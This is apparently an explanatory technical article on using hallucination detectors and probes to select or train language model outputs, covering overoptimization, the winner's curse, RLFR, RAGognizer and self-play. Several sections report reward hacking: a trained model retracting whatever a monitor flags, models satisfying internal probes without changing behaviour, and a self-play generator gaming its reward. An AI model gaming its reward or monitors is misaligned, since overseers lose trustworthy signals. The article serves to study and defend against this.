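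Sampling only when necessary saves more tokens. The program could generate one greedy chunk, score it, and sample eight alternatives only if the score is low. If 70% of greedy chunks pass, the program generates an average of 3.4 tokens per token kept (1 + 0.3 × 8), instead of eight. FOD already works roughly like this. The lookback detector would need a fixed threshold, and its score might drift as the answer gets longer. It would also need new accuracy tests, since most of the text would be greedy.

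### Fast attention and the lookback ratio

The lookback detector needs information from the full table of attention weights. Many modern systems compute attention with fast kernels (specialized programs for graphics processors) such as FlashAttention, which process tokens in blocks and never store that table. A developer may therefore have to switch to slower code that returns it.

The switch is only needed while the program generates text, because the detector only uses attention weights from those steps. The program can still read the documents with the fast kernel, which avoids building a very large table of weights. For a 1,000-token prompt, Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads would produce about a billion weights, compared with about a million for one step of generation.

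In principle, the detector doesn't need individual weights at all. The lookback ratio depends only on the total attention that each head gives to the context and to the generated text. A kernel can process these two parts separately and return, for each, the sum of the exponentiated attention scores before normalization. If these sums are S(context) and S(new), then

total attention on the context = S(context) / (S(context) + S(new))

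If the sums are 6 for the context and 4 for the generated text, the context receives 0.6 of the attention. Dividing each part's share by its number of tokens gives the two averages in the lookback ratio. Some fast kernels already return the logarithm of these sums so that programs can combine results from separate blocks. A developer could therefore keep most of the speed, but would have to modify the code that runs the model.

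## Selecting harder against an imperfect detector

With efficient batching, an operator could generate more than eight candidates per chunk. Because a real detector makes mistakes, each extra candidate is another chance for the program to find text that the detector wrongly scores high. With a perfect detector, more candidates could only help. The model's weights and the detector stay the same, but the text that reaches the user is no longer typical of the text on which researchers tested the detector.

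### Why the winner is usually overrated

We can think of a detector's score as the candidate's real support plus an error. If eight candidates are equally well supported and the errors follow a normal distribution, the program picks the candidate with the largest error, which averages 1.42 standard deviations above zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

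Even when the detector overrates the winning candidate, selection can still help. If higher-scoring candidates still tend to be better supported, selection improves support, but by less than you would expect from the scores. Overoptimization begins when selecting harder keeps raising the score but no longer improves support, or even reduces it.

### Eight candidates and a weak detector

Suppose a program chooses among eight independent candidates, each with a 20% chance of being ungrounded. The detector has an AUROC of 0.66, about what the lookback detector achieved on short windows from a new task. Its scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for each group, centered on 0 for ungrounded candidates and on a higher value for grounded ones. The AUROC determines the gap between the two centers:

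gap = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.66) = 0.58

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An ungrounded candidate with score x wins if the other seven all score lower. The chance that any one of them does is

F(x) = 0.8 × Φ(x − 0.58) + 0.2 × Φ(x)

Multiplying by the density of ungrounded scores, φ(x), and adding up over all possible scores gives

P(winner is ungrounded) = 8 × 0.2 × ∫ φ(x) × F(x)⁷ dx = 0.092

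So even this weak detector lowers the rate from 20% to about 9%. A perfect detector would fail only if all eight candidates were ungrounded, which happens about three times in a million.

The errors that remain are hard for the same detector to find. Ungrounded candidates that win have an average score of 1.73, compared with 0.58 for grounded candidates. Scoring the finished answer again with this detector would therefore miss most of the remaining errors. A threshold that works on ordinary text would also be too lenient for text the program has already selected.

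In this example, more candidates always help, though by less and less. This is because a higher score always means a better chance that the candidate is grounded. A small blind spot in the detector can change that. Suppose one candidate in 100 is ungrounded but always gets the top score, perhaps because it copies a sentence from the document and changes one name. Another 19 in 100 are ungrounded and score as before. The program then picks an ungrounded candidate this often:

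| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blind spot | 20.0% | 14.9% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| 1% always overrated | 20.0% | 15.9% | 14.5% | 15.8% | 21.0% | 50.2% |

With the blind spot, selecting from four candidates works best among these choices, and selecting from 16 is worse than not selecting at all. But the blind spot lowers the detector's AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.63, a drop that could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary test.

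### Shared errors and shifting scores

Real candidates aren't independent, because they all continue the same text. After words such as "Beyoncé earned an estimated", nearly all of them may be ungrounded. Suppose all eight candidates are ungrounded at one position in ten, and 11.1% are ungrounded at the other positions. The overall rate is still 20%, but the winner is now ungrounded about 14% of the time rather than 9%, even without a blind spot. Adding candidates can't bring this below 10%.

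The detector may also become less accurate as the answer grows. Developers usually measure AUROC on text that no detector has selected. After several rounds of selection, the answer so far contains only high-scoring chunks, and the detector's training data may have included little text like this. If the detector's AUROC fell to 0.55 on such text, the winner in the original example would be ungrounded about 16% of the time. A similar drop in accuracy may have contributed to the hidden-state classifiers' failure on XSum, though there are other possible explanations.

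### Where the idea comes from

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimization in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then used a smaller model to pick the best of n answers and the gold model to score its choice.

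As n increased, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output away from the model's ordinary output, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when tested with up to 60,000.

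Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 labeled pairs, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generating model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. These results are a reason for caution because groundedness detectors often have little training data. The lookback detector that guided generation, for example, was trained on 1,000 summaries. A simple classifier may need fewer examples than a reward model, though.

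Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a proxy score can mislead. If the score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is also normally distributed, then

expected rise in quality = rise in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the score is real. Quality grows more slowly than the score but never falls, much like in the first row of the table above. Falls in quality need another cause, and Gao and colleagues mostly attribute them to selection reaching text unlike the reward model's training data, where the patterns the model learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but not once they become extremely long. A groundedness detector might similarly learn that vague phrases are safe, and then favor text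 with almost no content.

### How far chunk-by-chunk selection moves the output

The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that SynCheck uses to compare predictions with and without the documents. Here it compares the probability of each output with and without selection. For the best of n candidates, it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues treat this formula as exact. It is exact if candidates never repeat or tie, and an upper bound otherwise. For example, if the model always writes the same chunk, choosing among eight copies changes nothing. With natural logarithms and n = 8, the formula gives 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats.

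A 96-token answer contains twelve eight-token chunks. The bounds for successive chunks add up, so Lookback Lens Guided Decoding can move the output by up to about 14 nats. Choosing once among eight complete answers moves it by at most 1.2 nats. Reaching the same total by choosing among complete answers would take about five million of them. The largest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 answers and reached about 10 nats.

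These figures don't show that chunk-by-chunk selection overoptimizes twelve times as much, because the formula counts every change in the output, whether or not it affects groundedness. Always keeping the alphabetically first candidate would change the output about as much. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the output and to overoptimize it.

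A program that picks one answer out of five million can find a flaw that appears in only one answer in a million, but a program that picks one chunk out of eight will rarely encounter such a flaw, even if it picks twelve times in a row.

Frequent flaws are a bigger problem. Over twelve chunks, the program scores 96 candidates. In the example where 1% of candidates always get the top score, about 62% of answers would contain at least one of these candidates, compared with 11% without selection. The average number of ungrounded chunks per answer would still fall, from 2.4 to 1.9, because the program avoids many ordinary errors. But more of the remaining errors would be ones the detector cannot catch.

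The total of 14 nats therefore mainly shows that the output could be far from the text used to test the detector. An operator would have to examine the selected text to find out whether this does harm.

### Finding the right number of candidates

Khalaf and colleagues studied how to choose the strength of selection. They argue that as n increases, the true quality can follow only four patterns:

- It keeps rising.
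- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises.
- It keeps falling.

This does not hold in general, because the curve for n can change direction more than once if quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases. The four patterns cover every case in which quality changes direction at most once as the score increases.

Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. It needs a sample of outputs with two scores each, one from the detector and one from a more trusted judge. The program converts the detector's scores into percentiles, written as u from 0 to 1. With n candidates, the winner's percentile has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, the turning point is the n for which

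∫ r(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

At this n, selecting slightly harder would not change the average quality. The curve may have more than one turning point, so it would be sensible to check a range of other values of n.

For groundedness, an operator could sample 64 candidates at each of several hundred points in real answers and have a trusted judge label them all. The operator could then use subsets of the same candidates to work out what the program would have chosen from any smaller number. Percentiles should be calculated among candidates with the same prefix, since only those compete with each other. The judge can be slow and expensive because the calibration only has to happen once, but it must not miss the same errors as the detector.

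Khalaf and colleagues also tested a gentler rule called soft best-of-n. Instead of always taking the top candidate, the program picks one at random, with

P(candidate) ∝ exp(λ × score)

When λ is zero, the program is equally likely to pick any candidate, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. If λ is 10 and two candidates score 0.9 and 0.8, the program picks the first 2.7 times as often as the second. Choosing randomly in this way limits the harm from an overrated candidate, but the program sometimes passes over a good one.

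An artificial test used 60,000 responses to one prompt, with the relationship between score and quality reversed for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than always taking the top score. A second experiment tested reward models with 44 million parameters, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true score rose and then fell, a suitable n or λ avoided the fall. Both experiments measured general quality according to a reward model, so we can't tell from them where the turning point lies for groundedness.

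### FOD with more samples

The most direct evidence on groundedness comes from Wu and colleagues, who used Llama 2 7B Chat and varied how many sentences FOD samples at each step. Larger samples produced more informative answers, but the share of supported propositions followed what they call a "U-shaped" pattern. They recommend modest numbers of samples and beams.

Taken literally, a U shape means that the supported share fell and then rose, whereas overoptimization would make it rise and then fall. The U shape may result from how FOD ends answers. With few samples, the search often finds no sentence that scores at least 0.85, so the answer ends early and consists mostly of its opening, which tends to be better supported. A few more samples let the search continue into harder material, which lowers the supported share. Still more samples help it find better sentences for that material, which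 raises the share again.

Comparing answers of equal length at each sample size would test this explanation. Without that comparison, the result suggests that sampling more isn't reliably better, but is weak evidence of overoptimization. A separate fact-checker measured the supported share, so the pattern isn't just a result of SynCheck scoring answers it was used to select.

### TokenHD and the best available answer

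Another way to test a detector is to compare its choice with the best choice available. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics. Its detector, TokenHD, gives each token in the text of a solution a probability of being wrong. It doesn't use the generating model's internal signals, and the task has no retrieved documents.

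They took Math-500 problems that GPT-4o mini had first answered incorrectly and generated ten new solutions to each. For 56.4% of the problems, at least one of the ten was correct, so a perfect selector would score 56.4%.

| Way of choosing among ten solutions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25.8% |
| Lowest average error probability | 31.8% |
| Lowest average over the worst 10% of tokens | 34.3% |
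| Lowest error probability of any single token | 35.2% |
| Perfect selector | 56.4% |

TokenHD clearly beat a majority vote, but even with the best rule, it picked a wrong solution in 38% of the cases where a correct one was available. Its token-level AUROC on incorrect solutions from the same problem set was 0.89, so this is another example of a good AUROC not guaranteeing good choices.

The winning rule is strange because it judges a solution by its single most trustworthy token. A longer solution has more chances to contain a token with a very low error probability, so the rule may partly reward length. Min and colleagues also appear to have compared the three rules on the same problems they used for the reported results, which would make 35.2% slightly optimistic because of the winner's curse.

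The experiment always used ten candidates, so it measures how much a detector misses but not whether selecting from more candidates makes the results worse. Checking a calculation also differs from checking whether a passage supports a claim, so a groundedness detector could come closer to its own ceiling or fall further short of it.

### Remedies during decoding

The simplest remedy is to sample fewer candidates, which also saves computing time. In the earlier table, going from eight candidates to four makes the result 2.3 percentage points worse if the detector has no blind spot, while going from four to 64 makes it almost 36 points worse if the detector has one. An operator who doesn't know which case applies should start with a small number and increase it only if independent checks support it. The evidence for grounded generation comes from Wu and colleagues' test of sample sizes, which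 favored modest ones.

An ensemble combines several detectors so that a candidate has to satisfy all or most of them. Khalaf and colleagues say that earlier work on reward models tried ensembles and other remedies "to varying success". There is also some evidence from grounded text. SynCheck's combination of signals was better for reranking than likelihood or AlignScore alone, and Wan and colleagues mixed several metrics to avoid overfitting to one.

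Ensembles only help if their members make different mistakes. If two detectors each overrate 1% of candidates, requiring both to approve would block nearly all of the overrated candidates if the detectors overrate different ones, but none if they overrate the same ones. Two detectors trained on RAGTruth could easily share the gaps in its labels, so a better pair might be a lookback detector and an entailment model trained on other data. Even then, an ensemble may not make it safe to sample more. SynCheck already combines signals, and FOD's supported share still didn't rise steadily with the number of samples.

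A likelihood term makes the program favor text that the model considers probable:

combined score = detector score + w × log P(candidate)

Suppose two chunks have detector scores of 0.95 and 0.93 and log probabilities of −30 and −12. With w = 0.01, their combined scores are 0.65 and 0.81, so the program picks the second chunk. Adding the log probability term should help against broken or bizarre text that the detector wrongly scores highly. It does little against a fluent, familiar claim that isn't in the documents, because the model may give it a high probability. Sampling already favors probable text, so the term counts probability a second time.

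The evidence from grounded text generation is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' tests, reranking by likelihood alone barely improved on greedy decoding. The success of Wan and colleagues' lookahead method supports combining likelihood with a faithfulness score, but it doesn't show that likelihood protected the system from overoptimization. To test that, researchers could increase the number of candidates and compare results with and without the likelihood term.

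An operator can also watch for overoptimization with a held-out detector, which scores the selected text but does not affect the selection. Suppose the operator tries 4, 8 and 16 candidates. The guiding detector's average score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, while the held-out detector's average goes from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.71. Going from 8 to 16 candidates was probably too much. Gao and colleagues used the same design, with the gold model as the held-out scorer.

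The held-out detector should have different inputs and training data from the guiding one, or both may overrate the same text and their scores may rise together. If the operator uses the held-out detector to tune many settings, it gradually becomes part of the selection, so the operator also needs fresh human labels from time to time. For grounded generation, Wu and colleagues' sample-size test comes closest to this kind of check, because a separate fact-checker graded the output. They plotted the supported share and the number of propositions. Adding SynCheck's average score to that plot would show whether the score kept rising while the supported share fell.

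## Training the generator with the detector's signal

A developer can use the detector's scores to train the language model to write fewer ungrounded statements, whereas choosing among candidates leaves the model unchanged. The trained model could answer at normal speed, without generating extra candidates.

Training changes the generator's weights, and so changes the hidden states that an internal detector reads. Suppose a probe computes σ(w · h + b) from a sentence's hidden state h and returns σ(2), or 0.88. After training, the same sentence produces a different h, and the same probe might return σ(−1), or 0.27. Both training and selecting among finished outputs can favor text that the detector misjudges, but only training can change the score of a given text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained against internal monitors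 can sometimes satisfy the monitor without changing their behavior as intended.

### How RLFR works

Reinforcement learning scores a model's several attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. In RLFR ("reinforcement learning from feature rewards"), most of the score comes from probes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues developed RLFR at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of language models, and described it in *Features as Rewards* (2026).

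In this closed-book task, Gemma 3 12B writes long factual answers to prompts from LongFact++, a dataset by Obeso and colleagues, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the claims with web search. Like those of Obeso and colleagues, these probes detect false statements rather than ungrounded ones. To use the method with retrieval, a developer would have to label claims by whether the retrieved passages support them, and the results could be quite different.

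Gemini labeled about five million claims and marked 23% of them as unsupported. Prasad and colleagues used its labels to train four probes, which work together as follows:

1. The localization probe finds the parts of an answer that make checkable claims, such as names, dates and citations.
2. The classification probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false. The program acts on claims that score at least 0.7.
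3. In a separate prompt, the program tells the model that the claim may be wrong. The model maintains, retracts or corrects it in a short passage.
4. The retraction probe or the correction probe estimates whether the passage resolves the error. This estimate becomes the reward.

The maximum reward is 0.95 for a correction and 0.65 for a retraction, because a correction must supply the right detail as well as withdraw the wrong one. The original Gemma also judges each passage. Unreadable passages get a reward of −0.2, and vague ones get 0.

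To compute the reward, the program runs text from the model being trained through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applies the probes to the copy's hidden states. Because the probes never use the hidden states of the model being trained, that model can raise its reward only by generating different text. The reward can still be wrong, since text that the probes mistakenly score highly on the frozen copy still earns a reward.

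Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Having Gemini check the same passages would have cost about $344,000 in search fees alone.

### Where the 58% comes from

The trained model also uses the probes when it answers. When the classification probe flags a claim, the program inserts the model's correction or retraction after the claim, and the model continues from there. In the best-of-32 version, the model writes 32 passages for each flagged claim. A majority vote decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and the reward probe picks the best of the passages that do so.

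This table averages three runs on the 999 test prompts. The number of false claims left excludes those the model resolved but includes true claims it wrongly withdrew or replaced.

| System | False claims left per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Original model with monitoring | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model without monitoring | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with monitoring, one passage per claim | 7.6 | 57% |
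| Trained model with monitoring, best of 32 | 7.4 | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues divide the 58% into three parts. The trained model makes fewer false claims even without monitoring, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Another 35 points come from inserted corrections leading the model to make fewer false claims later in the answer. The last 13 come from false claims that the inserted passages resolve.

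Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the monitor running. Even the original model achieved more than half of the total reduction with monitoring, mainly because of the effect on later text. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's article about the study, suggests that corrections stop errors from compounding and may also make the model more careful in general.

The inserted corrections also make the answer harder to read. The program doesn't delete the false claim, so the reader sees the claim followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that".

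Training still worked better than selection on claims that the monitor had rightly flagged. The original model resolved 17% of these claims with one passage, 31% with the best of 32 passages, and 34% with the best of 256. The trained model resolved 52% with one passage.

Additional training data alone doesn't explain the gain either. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections and retractions collected for the probes gave a 39% reduction with monitoring, in a single run, and no reduction without it. The quality of the reward also matters. In an earlier version of the project, Gemma graded its own passages in words, and training on those grades made it write more false claims.

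### Whether the probes stayed accurate

The classification probe's AUROC was 0.94 before training, but that test used claims that Gemini had already located. In live use, the classification probe depends on the localization probe and on the trained model's hidden states. Prasad and colleagues report that 85% of its flags were correct in live use and that it found 56% of the false claims.

In their detailed results, the monitor found 62% of the false claims before training and 61% after when the program didn't insert corrections. With corrections inserted, this fell from 62% to 56%. The drop may have occurred because training and corrections removed the errors that were easier to detect, or because the hidden states had changed. Running the monitor with both models on the same answers from before training would distinguish these explanations.

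Prasad and colleagues compared how well the reward probes worked on the hidden states of the trained model and the original model. They had the trained model write 32 passages for each flagged claim, then had the probes choose among them using either model's hidden states. In both cases, about 55% of the chosen passages resolved the error, so the trained model's states remained as useful for ranking as the original model's.

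Selecting passages with the probes helped less after training. Choosing among 32 passages raised the share of resolved claims by 14 percentage points for the original model, but by only 3 points, from 52% to 55%, for the trained one. The trained model's passages may have become too similar to offer much choice, or the remaining errors may be ones that the probes can't detect. Combining training and selection will therefore probably help less than the sum of their separate gains.

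### Signs of reward hacking

The success rates during training show the model first taking an easy way to earn rewards. These figures cover claims that the monitor had rightly flagged, with one passage per claim:

| Training step | Corrected | Properly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 30.8% |
| 300 | 13.5% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
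| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |

By step 60, the model was retracting far more claims and correcting fewer. Prasad and colleagues had expected retractions to be easier to learn, so the program lowers the reward for retractions whenever they exceed 40% of the total. This pushed the model towards corrections. The total fell again between steps 300 and 360. That may only reflect the continued move to corrections, which fail more often, but it is a reason to doubt that longer training always helps.

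More worryingly, the trained model maintained almost none of the true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged, whereas the original model maintained 29% to 43% of them, depending on the run. The published reward rules give no credit for maintaining a claim, so the model learned to change whatever the monitor flagged. The monitor wrongly flags about one true claim per answer. The 58% already accounts for this, but a user might mind losing a true statement more than the average reflects. A retrieval system trained this way could withdraw statements that its documents support, unless the reward included some credit for keeping them.

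Inserted corrections also derailed about 3% of answers. One was about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case. The model incorrectly wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

Training did little harm on other measures. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Gemini rated its answers better than the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons. The trained model's scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

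Gemini graded the main results with the same procedure it had used to label the probes' training data, so Gemini and the probes may make the same mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

### RAGognizer's different objective

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) wrote questions for models to answer from retrieved documents. The questions covered facts that appeared on Wikipedia with references dated after May 23, 2024, too recent for the models to have learned in training. Half of the prompts included the passage with the answer, and the other half included only similar but irrelevant passages. Four models answered all 4,623 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the ungrounded tokens. When one person checked the labels on 100 responses, their F1 was 95.4%.

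RAGognizer attaches a small neural network, the detection head, to the middle layer of the generator. It then trains the head and a set of small additions to the generator's layers together, by minimizing

total loss = next-token loss + λ × detection loss

The next-token loss is low when the model predicts the words of the training response. For each token, the detection loss is

−[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

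Here y is 1 if the token is ungrounded and 0 if it is grounded, and p is the head's estimated probability that the token is ungrounded. λ is 1, so both losses count equally.

Suppose a training response says that a museum has free admission, which its leaflet doesn't mention. If the head gives "free" a p of 0.9, the loss for that token is 0.11, and if p is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training therefore pushes the hidden states to make this error easier to detect. A penalty equal to p would instead favor the lower p, even though the error is still there. For a grounded token, the detection loss correctly favors a low p.

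This removes the direct incentive to hide errors but doesn't explain why the model should make fewer. The detection loss penalizes the model only for representing a token in a way that the head misclassifies, not for writing an ungrounded token. Ridder and colleagues' explanation is that a clearer internal distinction between grounded and ungrounded text also helps the model generate better text.

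### RAGognizer's results and refusals

Ridder and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on reference answers alone, without the detection head. The table calls this "text only":

| Measure | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, text only | Llama 2 7B, RAGognizer | Qwen3 4B, original | Qwen3 4B, RAGognizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| When the passages contain the answer | 43.0% | 60.9% | 15.5% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
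| When they don't | 70.9% | 26.8% | 11.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Refusals | 23.0% | 66.6% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Well-formed responses | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Relevant responses | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

For Llama 2, the hallucination rate fell by more than three quarters. About two thirds of the drop came from prompts whose passages didn't contain the answer, where the right response is to refuse.

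The number of refusals nearly doubled, which could mean that the model had become too cautious. Ridder and colleagues also report how often the model correctly chose between answering and refusing, which rose from 63.1% to 91.5%. Since half of the prompts are answerable, the two figures determine both kinds of refusal:

wrong refusals = refusal rate − rate of correct choices + 50%

right refusals = refusal rate + rate of correct choices − 50%

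The model's refusals became more accurate. It wrongly refused 4% of answerable questions, down from about 10%, and correctly refused 87% of unanswerable ones, up from about 36%. The text-only model refused about 58% of the answerable questions.

The answers also stayed well-formed and relevant, but an answer could pass both tests and still leave out half of the useful information. Ridder and colleagues don't count supported facts, so we can't calculate the loss of content as we did for FOD.

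Qwen3 4B, a newer model, hallucinated in only 5.6% of its responses before RAGognizer, which lowered the rate by two percentage points. The large gain with Llama 2 is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from current models.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the detection loss. The next-token loss trained the model on responses from the dataset, while the text-only version learned from different texts. If Llama 2 trained on the responses of all four models, as the dataset's description suggests, it may have learned to refuse partly by imitating the better ones. A version trained on the same responses with λ set to 0 would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

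After this training, Llama 2's hidden states also separated ungrounded from grounded tokens better. The AUROC at the middle layer rose from 78.9% to 89.6%, while text-only training did not improve it. This test seems to have used the dataset's existing responses rather than new ones from the trained model, so it does not show that a detector would find the errors remaining in 13.3% of the new responses. Those errors may be harder to detect.

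Ridder and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only single questions and answers, relied on automatic labels, used one value of λ, and didn't check whether the model got worse at other tasks.

### Frozen readers and retrained probes

Running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, as in RLFR, prevents the trained model's changing hidden states from affecting the reward. This takes extra computing time during training, but not afterwards. Goodfire describes the probes' continued accuracy as "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues say that further training could weaken the protection. The text given to the frozen copy also gradually becomes less like the text its probes were trained on. Prasad and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from a reference version, but they replaced that version with the current model every 192 steps, so the total change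 could keep growing.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also tested a method that scores text before fine-tuning begins. The original Gemma 3 1B wrote five replies to each comment, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and the model was then fine-tuned to prefer the least toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. After fine-tuning, the probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.977, and separate probes not used in training had 0.938.

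In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz penalized the model directly for high probe scores while it learned from toxic comments. The AUROC of the probes used for training fell slightly, from 0.974 with ordinary training to between 0.942 and 0.958. New probes trained on the changed model reached 0.957 to 0.973. They conclude that retraining probes afterwards is usually enough and that large ensembles add little. Each result comes from one run of a small model, and toxicity is easier to recognize from text than a subtle misreading of a document.

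A developer can also retrain the probes during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares fixed probes with continuously updated ones. The fixed probes read the model as it changes, unlike RLFR's probes, which read a frozen copy. Only continuous updating greatly reduced harmful responses, and it also improved honesty in a separate experiment. New probes trained at the end could still detect both harmfulness and honesty.

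Those updates reused the original labeled examples. The program ran the old text through the changed model and fitted the probes to its new hidden states. This corrects for drift without new labeling, but it can't train a probe to detect errors missing from the old examples. For groundedness, the developer would also need to collect new answers from the trained model and have people label whether the passages support them.

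### Training a detector and generator in turns

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) automates the supply of new examples. It starts with two copies of one model. One learns to write ungrounded answers that are hard to detect, and the other learns to detect them. Training alternates between the copies, with one held fixed while the other learns. The detector works from text rather than hidden states, and the generator only produces training examples, not answers for users.

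On RAGTruth, this process raised the detector's average F1 from 67.4 to 72.9 after one round, 73.8 after two and 74.3 after three. Training the same starting detector by reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's human labels gave 70.1. Yang and colleagues also ran two rounds with a fixed generator to test whether a changing one matters. With the changing generator, the detector's score on a collection of eleven fact-checking datasets rose from 83.8 after the first round to 84.4 after the second. With the fixed generator, it fell from 83.3 to 73.6, which suggests that more training on the same kind of error can make a detector worse.

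The new labels also need checking, because the program labels everything from the generator as ungrounded. Without safeguards, the generator learned to write grounded answers, which earned the highest reward because the detector correctly didn't flag them. None of ten sampled answers was actually ungrounded. With checks for contradictions, unsupported names and evasive replies, nine of the ten sampled were. These samples are small, but the difference between them is large.

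### Independent audits

An overall score can rise even as groundedness falls. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) studied a medical system that retrieves evidence before answering. When training rewarded only the outcome, a composite score for five qualities rose from 3.42 to 3.65, but the answers became less faithful to the evidence. Adding a separate reward for faithfulness raised the score for factual support from 2.82 to 4.55. An audit should therefore report groundedness separately, even if it also measures correctness and style.

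People should also read some of the answers. In one example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the trained model treated a dangerous request as a cooking question and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas instead of refusing. The reply was harmless but didn't make sense as a response. A model trained for groundedness could similarly give an answer that is well supported but doesn't address the question.

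For a retrieval system, the auditors could collect fresh answers from the model before and after training and have people label them blind. They should check each answer against its passages and count the supported facts, wrong refusals, and correct statements that the model withdrew. The auditors can use the same labels to test the detector separately on the answers from before and after training, at the same false-alarm rate. The developer shouldn't use those answers for further training, because the next audit would not be independent.
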